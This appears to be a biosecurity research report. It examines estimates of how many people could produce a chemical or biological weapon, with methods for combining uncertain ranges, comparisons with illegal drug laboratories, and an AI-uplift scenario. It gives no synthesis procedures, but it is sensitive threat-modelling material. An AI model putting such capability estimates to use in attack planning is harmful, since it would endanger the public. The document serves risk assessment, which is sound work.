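The estimate has no row for people without a chemistry credential. About 160 million Americans would fall in that group under Righetti's method. If 0.1% of them were capable, the share Righetti uses for biology, they would add 160,000 people, more than the whole high estimate. Illegal drug production is the best available evidence on whether to add this row, because it involves people without degrees doing chemistry.

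Small methamphetamine laboratories used to be common in the United States. At the peak in 2004, police reported more than 20,000 methamphetamine laboratory incidents to the Drug Enforcement Administration, more than a quarter of the number of chemists employed at the time. An incident could be a dump site or abandoned equipment, and one person could cause several. American drug agencies have generally said that the people behind small laboratories had little or no training in chemistry and learned a recipe from someone else. This description rests on investigators' impressions, because there seems to be no systematic count of these people's education.

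Larger producers appear to treat skill as scarce. Europol and the Drug Enforcement Administration reported in 2022 that Mexican specialists had worked in European methamphetamine laboratories. Producers would have little need for these specialists if anyone nearby could quickly learn the job. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that Mexican cartels were recruiting university chemistry students, partly to work out how to make ingredients the cartels had been importing. Following a known recipe and solving a new problem seem to require different people, much as Jia and colleagues argue for biology.

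The Asymmetric Threats Analysis Center (2025) finds that some criminals can carry out attacks at least as sophisticated as those of ideological attackers, which is another reason to take criminals' abilities seriously.

But making drugs is only partly comparable to making weapons. Drug makers can learn from experienced people, repeat the same process many times and pay for their mistakes out of sales. Someone trying to make a weapon would usually have no teacher and few chances to practise, and an error with a highly toxic product could be fatal. Drug makers have also settled on methods that untrained people can manage, so their success is weak evidence that such people could manage harder tasks.

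Drug makers would barely change the total. If 20,000 people were making drugs and 1% to 5% of them had the reference skill (an assumption), they would add 200 to 1,000 people, at most 6% of the low estimate. They matter more as evidence that people can learn some practical chemistry without a degree, but that evidence is not enough to determine whether 0.1% of the population could reach the reference skill or only 0.001%.

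After the United States restricted retail sales of a key ingredient in 2005 and 2006, the number of incidents soon fell by more than half, although the people who had run the laboratories were as skilled as before.

### Whether degrees work better for chemistry

Degrees are a better proxy for the number of trained people in chemistry than in biology. The yearly degree figures go back more than sixty years, and the number of graduates estimated from them agrees with a survey of graduates. The doctorate data separate organic chemists from most of those who work with instruments or computers. Chemistry bachelor's graduates are also more likely than biology graduates to work in their field.

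A degree count is a worse way to estimate how many people could carry out a chemical attack than a biological one. In chemistry, technicians and plant workers have a larger share of the relevant practical experience, illegal drug makers have shown that some synthesis needs no formal training, and some attacks need no synthesis at all. In biology, nearly everyone who has performed the reference technique has passed through a university laboratory, so a degree count at least starts with the right population. Chemistry graduates are better counted, but they probably include a smaller share of the people who could carry out an attack.

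## Stating the uncertainty and judging a finished estimate

The chemistry estimate runs from 17,000 to 110,000 people. Its ends come from setting every skill share low or every one high, so the range doesn't show how likely it is to contain the true number. For biology, Righetti gives each factor a range that should contain the true value with 90% probability, and an analyst can combine these into a 90% range for the number of people.

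### Multiplying two ranges

Righetti estimates that 40,000 to 400,000 people with laboratory biology PhDs could afford the equipment and that 5% to 50% of them have the skill. Multiplying the two low ends gives 2,000 capable people, and multiplying the two high ends gives 200,000. The result is too wide for a 90% range, because both factors would have to be extreme in the same direction to reach either end. If the errors in the two factors are unrelated, it is a 98% range.

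A better method treats each factor as *lognormal*, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. The true value is then as likely to be less than half the central value as more than double it. This shape suits headcounts because they are products of several uncertain factors, which tend to be roughly lognormal. Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Expanded Fermi Solution for Risk Assessment* illustrates this by simulating many such products and drawing a lognormal curve over the results.

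The central value is the square root of the product of the low and high ends. *The statistical basis of Fermi estimates* uses the population of Chile as an example. One million seems much too low and 100 million much too high, so the central estimate is 10 million, about half the real figure.

The whole calculation takes four formulas, where σ measures how wide a range is on the log scale:

**median = √(low × high)**

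**σ = ln(high / low) / 3.29**

**σ² of a product = σ² of the first factor + σ² of the second**

**mean = median × e^(σ²/2)**

(The 3.29 is the number of standard deviations between the two ends of a 90% range.)

For PhDs, the median headcount is about 126,000 and the median skill share is 15.8%, so the median number of capable people is 20,000. The high end of each factor is ten times its low end, so each σ is 0.70 and each σ² is 0.49. The two σ² values add to 0.98, which gives the product a σ of 0.99. Its 90% range runs from the median divided by 5.1 to the median times 5.1, or about 4,000 to 100,000. The mean is 20,000 × 1.63, or about 33,000.

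| Group | Median | Mean | 90% range | Righetti's published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 20,000 | 33,000 | 4,000–100,000 | 33,000 (4,000–100,000) |
| STEM bachelors | 126,000 | 260,000 | 18,000–910,000 | 250,000 (20,000–1 million) |
| Everyone else | 63,000 | 130,000 | 9,000–450,000 | 130,000 (8,000–500,000) |

The match is close in every row, and it shows that the published group figures are means. (The last row uses the lower of Righetti's two skill shares for this group, 0.05%, with its range of 0.005% to 0.2%.)

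Righetti uses a beta distribution for fractions because a lognormal share can exceed 100%. With the PhDs' range, that would happen only 0.4% of the time, so the simpler lognormal method is good enough here.

### Mean or median

The median estimate of the number of capable STEM bachelors is 126,000. The true number can't be below zero, but it could be many hundreds of thousands above the median, and these high values pull the mean up to 260,000. There is a 73% chance that the true number is below the mean, and the highest tenth of the possible values contributes almost half of the mean.

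The median is the better estimate of how many capable people there are, since the true number is equally likely to be above or below it. The mean is the right input for calculating expected harm, such as when multiplying the number of capable people by the yearly rate of attempts. A comment under *Point estimates are fine for multiplication, lossy for division*, a forum post about rough estimates, gives the formula for the mean and warns that using the median instead makes the expected value too low.

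Medians also can't be added the way means can. After allowing for practical obstacles and the police, Righetti estimates that 22,000 PhDs, 100,000 people with STEM bachelor's degrees and 49,000 others are capable. These figures sum to 171,000, but the published total is 89,000. Drawing the three groups independently from their published ranges gives a median total of about 90,000, so the published total is almost certainly a median, while the three group figures are means. An analyst who multiplied 89,000 by a rate of attempts would understate the expected number of attackers by 40% to 50%. Without the allowance for obstacles and the police, the median total is roughly 275,000 and the mean is about 420,000.

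A drawback of the mean is that it depends heavily on how wide the analyst makes the range. If the range for the STEM bachelors' skill share were ten times wider, from 0.03% to 12.6%, the median would stay at 126,000, but the mean would rise from 260,000 to roughly 700,000 just because the analyst was less sure. The same forum comment suggests cutting off the top of the distribution if its extreme values aren't believable. Righetti gave similar advice to the model's reviewers and also told them to think about the worst case separately.

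### Where the uncertainty comes from

Because the factors' σ² values sum to the total σ², an analyst can work out each factor's share of it. For STEM bachelors, σ² is 0.18 for the headcount and 1.26 for the skill share, so the skill share accounts for 88% of the uncertainty.

| | PhDs | STEM bachelors |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty from the headcount | 50% | 12% |
| Uncertainty from the skill share | 50% | 88% |
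| High end ÷ low end of the answer | 26 | 51 |
| The same, if the headcount were known exactly | 10 | 40 |
| The same, if the skill share were known exactly | 10 | 4 |

A perfect count of STEM graduates would narrow the range only from 18,000–910,000 to 20,000–800,000. A perfect measurement of the share who have the necessary skills would narrow it to about 63,000–253,000. The uncertainty divides the same way for everyone else. As in chemistry, a laboratory trial would therefore narrow the estimate far more than better degree statistics would.

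For PhDs, the headcount and the average skill share matter equally, but the calculation treats them as unrelated. They are probably negatively correlated, because a longer list of fields raises the headcount and lowers the average skill share. If their correlation on the log scale is −0.5, the 90% range for PhDs shrinks to about 6,300–63,000 and the mean falls to about 26,000. An analyst can get some of this narrowing by fixing the list of fields before asking experts about the skill share, so that they all judge the same group.

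These ranges are judgements, and experts can be far off, as the virologists were about the Active Site trial. The percentages in the table show which of Righetti's inputs matter most, but not whether the ranges are wide enough.

### How AI help would change the ranking

In Righetti's AI coaching scenario, the share of people with the necessary skills rises from 20% to 40% among PhDs and from 1% to 11% among STEM bachelor's graduates. With the central headcounts, this raises the ratio of capable STEM bachelor's graduates to capable PhDs from about 7 to about 37.

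The scenario also doubles the rate at which people without PhDs try to make a virus as a weapon, assuming that better odds of success would tempt more of them. The last two columns below multiply the number of capable people by these attempt rates, before allowing for practical obstacles or the police.

| Group | Capable people today | Capable people in the scenario | Share of laboratory successes today | Share in the scenario |
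|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 30,000 | 60,000 | 53% | 9% |
| STEM bachelors | 200,000 | 2.2 million | 35% | 69% |
| Everyone else | 200,000 | 2 million | 12% | 21% |

On these figures, someone who succeeds in the laboratory today is slightly more likely than not to have a relevant PhD. In the scenario, more than nine in ten of those who succeed would not have one. Even at today's attempt rates, the PhDs' share would fall to 17%. A company that concentrated its safety tests on experts would then be neglecting the group that includes most of the people who succeed.

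This is a hypothetical scenario in which Righetti set the rise to 11% as a threshold for concern and then worked out what would follow. The doubling among PhDs and the higher attempt rates are guesses about side effects. Six subject-matter experts who reviewed the model expected a smaller change. Their median estimate of the number of people who could engineer a virus rose from 75,000 to 350,000, a little under fivefold, while Righetti's rose from 89,000 to 981,000, about elevenfold.

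The best measurement so far is also much lower than the scenario's figure. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in the Active Site trial and estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If these multipliers applied to the 1% skill share, there would be about 280,000 capable STEM bachelor's graduates at the central estimate and 520,000 at the top of the range, compared with 2.2 million in the scenario.

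That comparison may not hold for current systems, since the trial used models from mid-2025. Rodriguez and colleagues found that those models performed much worse than 2026 models on badly written questions, which beginners are likely to ask. The researchers expect that later trials could find a larger effect.

Gains on written tests are a poor substitute for a new trial, partly because they vary widely with the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, AI more than tripled novices' overall accuracy. But on the one test where everyone received the main research paper, novices with AI scored 0.53 and those without it scored 0.58, a difference too small to mean much. The researchers suspect that AI would have helped novices search for information, which the paper made unnecessary.

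### Is an order of magnitude enough?

With ranges this wide, an analyst could reasonably round to the nearest power of ten. The estimate of 89,000 has a published range of 23,000 to 405,000, and "about 100,000" is harder to mistake for a count. The uncertainty grows with each step of the model. Righetti found that the reviewers' ranges typically spanned about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the risk of an epidemic and three for the expected deaths.

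Rounding to a power of ten discards differences that matter. The median and mean for PhDs, 20,000 and 33,000, come from the same distribution, but on a log scale the median rounds to 10,000 and the mean to 100,000. In the AI scenario, the experts' estimate and Righetti's would both round to a rise from 100,000 to 1 million, although one is a fivefold increase and the other is elevenfold. A company deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards would want to know the size of the increase.

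A related objection, raised in an exchange on *making better estimates with scarce information*, is that people can easily invent a range by intuition, so a single figure is more transparent when evidence is sparse. The reply there is that an objective estimate faithfully represents what is known, even if the result looks more uncertain. The point about intuition is fair, since many of the ranges here are intuitive. But so are the single figures, and a reader can at least dispute a stated range of 5% to 50%.

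A sensible compromise is to round the median to one significant figure and always give the range, the tier and the date with it, since each rules out a common misreading. For example, "As of 2025, about 20,000 people worldwide have a laboratory biology PhD, the skill to produce an influenza virus and enough money for the equipment. The number is probably between 4,000 and 100,000."

### Seven checks for a reviewer

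A reader can find most of the problems in a finished estimate by asking seven questions. The table applies them to Righetti's estimate, which is easier to check than most because Righetti published much of the working.

| Question | Answer for Righetti's estimate | Effect on the number |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tier defined? | Yes for the two groups with degrees, but "everyone else" has no credential | Nearly a third to a half of the capable people are in the undefined group |
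| Are skill and access kept apart? | No, the headcounts include only people who could afford the equipment | Without this filter, the PhD headcount rises by two-thirds and "everyone else" more than triples |
| Are people counted twice? | Yes, STEM graduates are also in "everyone else" | At most about 5% too high |
| Are the filters independent? | No, but the study adjusts for this | Unclear, because the text and the table differ |
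| What is left out? | People over 64, and people who would borrow money or use an employer's laboratory | Too low by an unknown amount |
| Does a second list agree? | The one used as a check is private | Readers can't tell |
| How old are the data? | Doctorate data from 2019 and 2022; skill shares from before the Active Site trial | Small for the headcounts, possibly large for the skill shares |

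Applying the fourth question to Righetti's estimate reveals an inconsistency. In the text, Righetti raises the success rate against practical obstacles from about 20% to 50% for the less trained groups, to allow for the overlap between laboratory and practical success, but the table uses 26%. The summary also labels these rates as the share of people who would be "caught or stopped", when they are the share who would get through. A reader who took the label literally would count the people who were stopped instead of those who got through.

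Reviewers raised two of the omissions. One saw no reason to exclude people over 65, and another asked why an attacker couldn't take out a loan. Accounting for either would raise the estimate. A third reviewer thought the group without STEM degrees was too large, and reducing it would lower the estimate.

A second estimate is useful only if it is independent of the first. The eleven reviewers (six experts and five superforecasters) mostly gave medians close to Righetti's, but they had already read a draft with Righetti's reasoning. Some of their individual ranges didn't overlap, so the reviewers disagreed more than their medians suggest.

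Sharkey's estimate, which Olvera reports, is a more independent comparison. It implies 25,000 skilled Americans, well above the 8,300 PhDs that Righetti's inputs imply, and above even the 21,000 they imply at the highest skill share. But Sharkey's group includes students and covers all the life sciences, so the two estimates don't clearly conflict.

The age of the data matters much more for the skill shares than for the degree statistics. Using the 2024 doctorate figures instead of those for 2022 changes the yearly number of graduates by about 1%, but the skill shares come from opinions that experts gave before the Active Site trial and the AI models of 2026.
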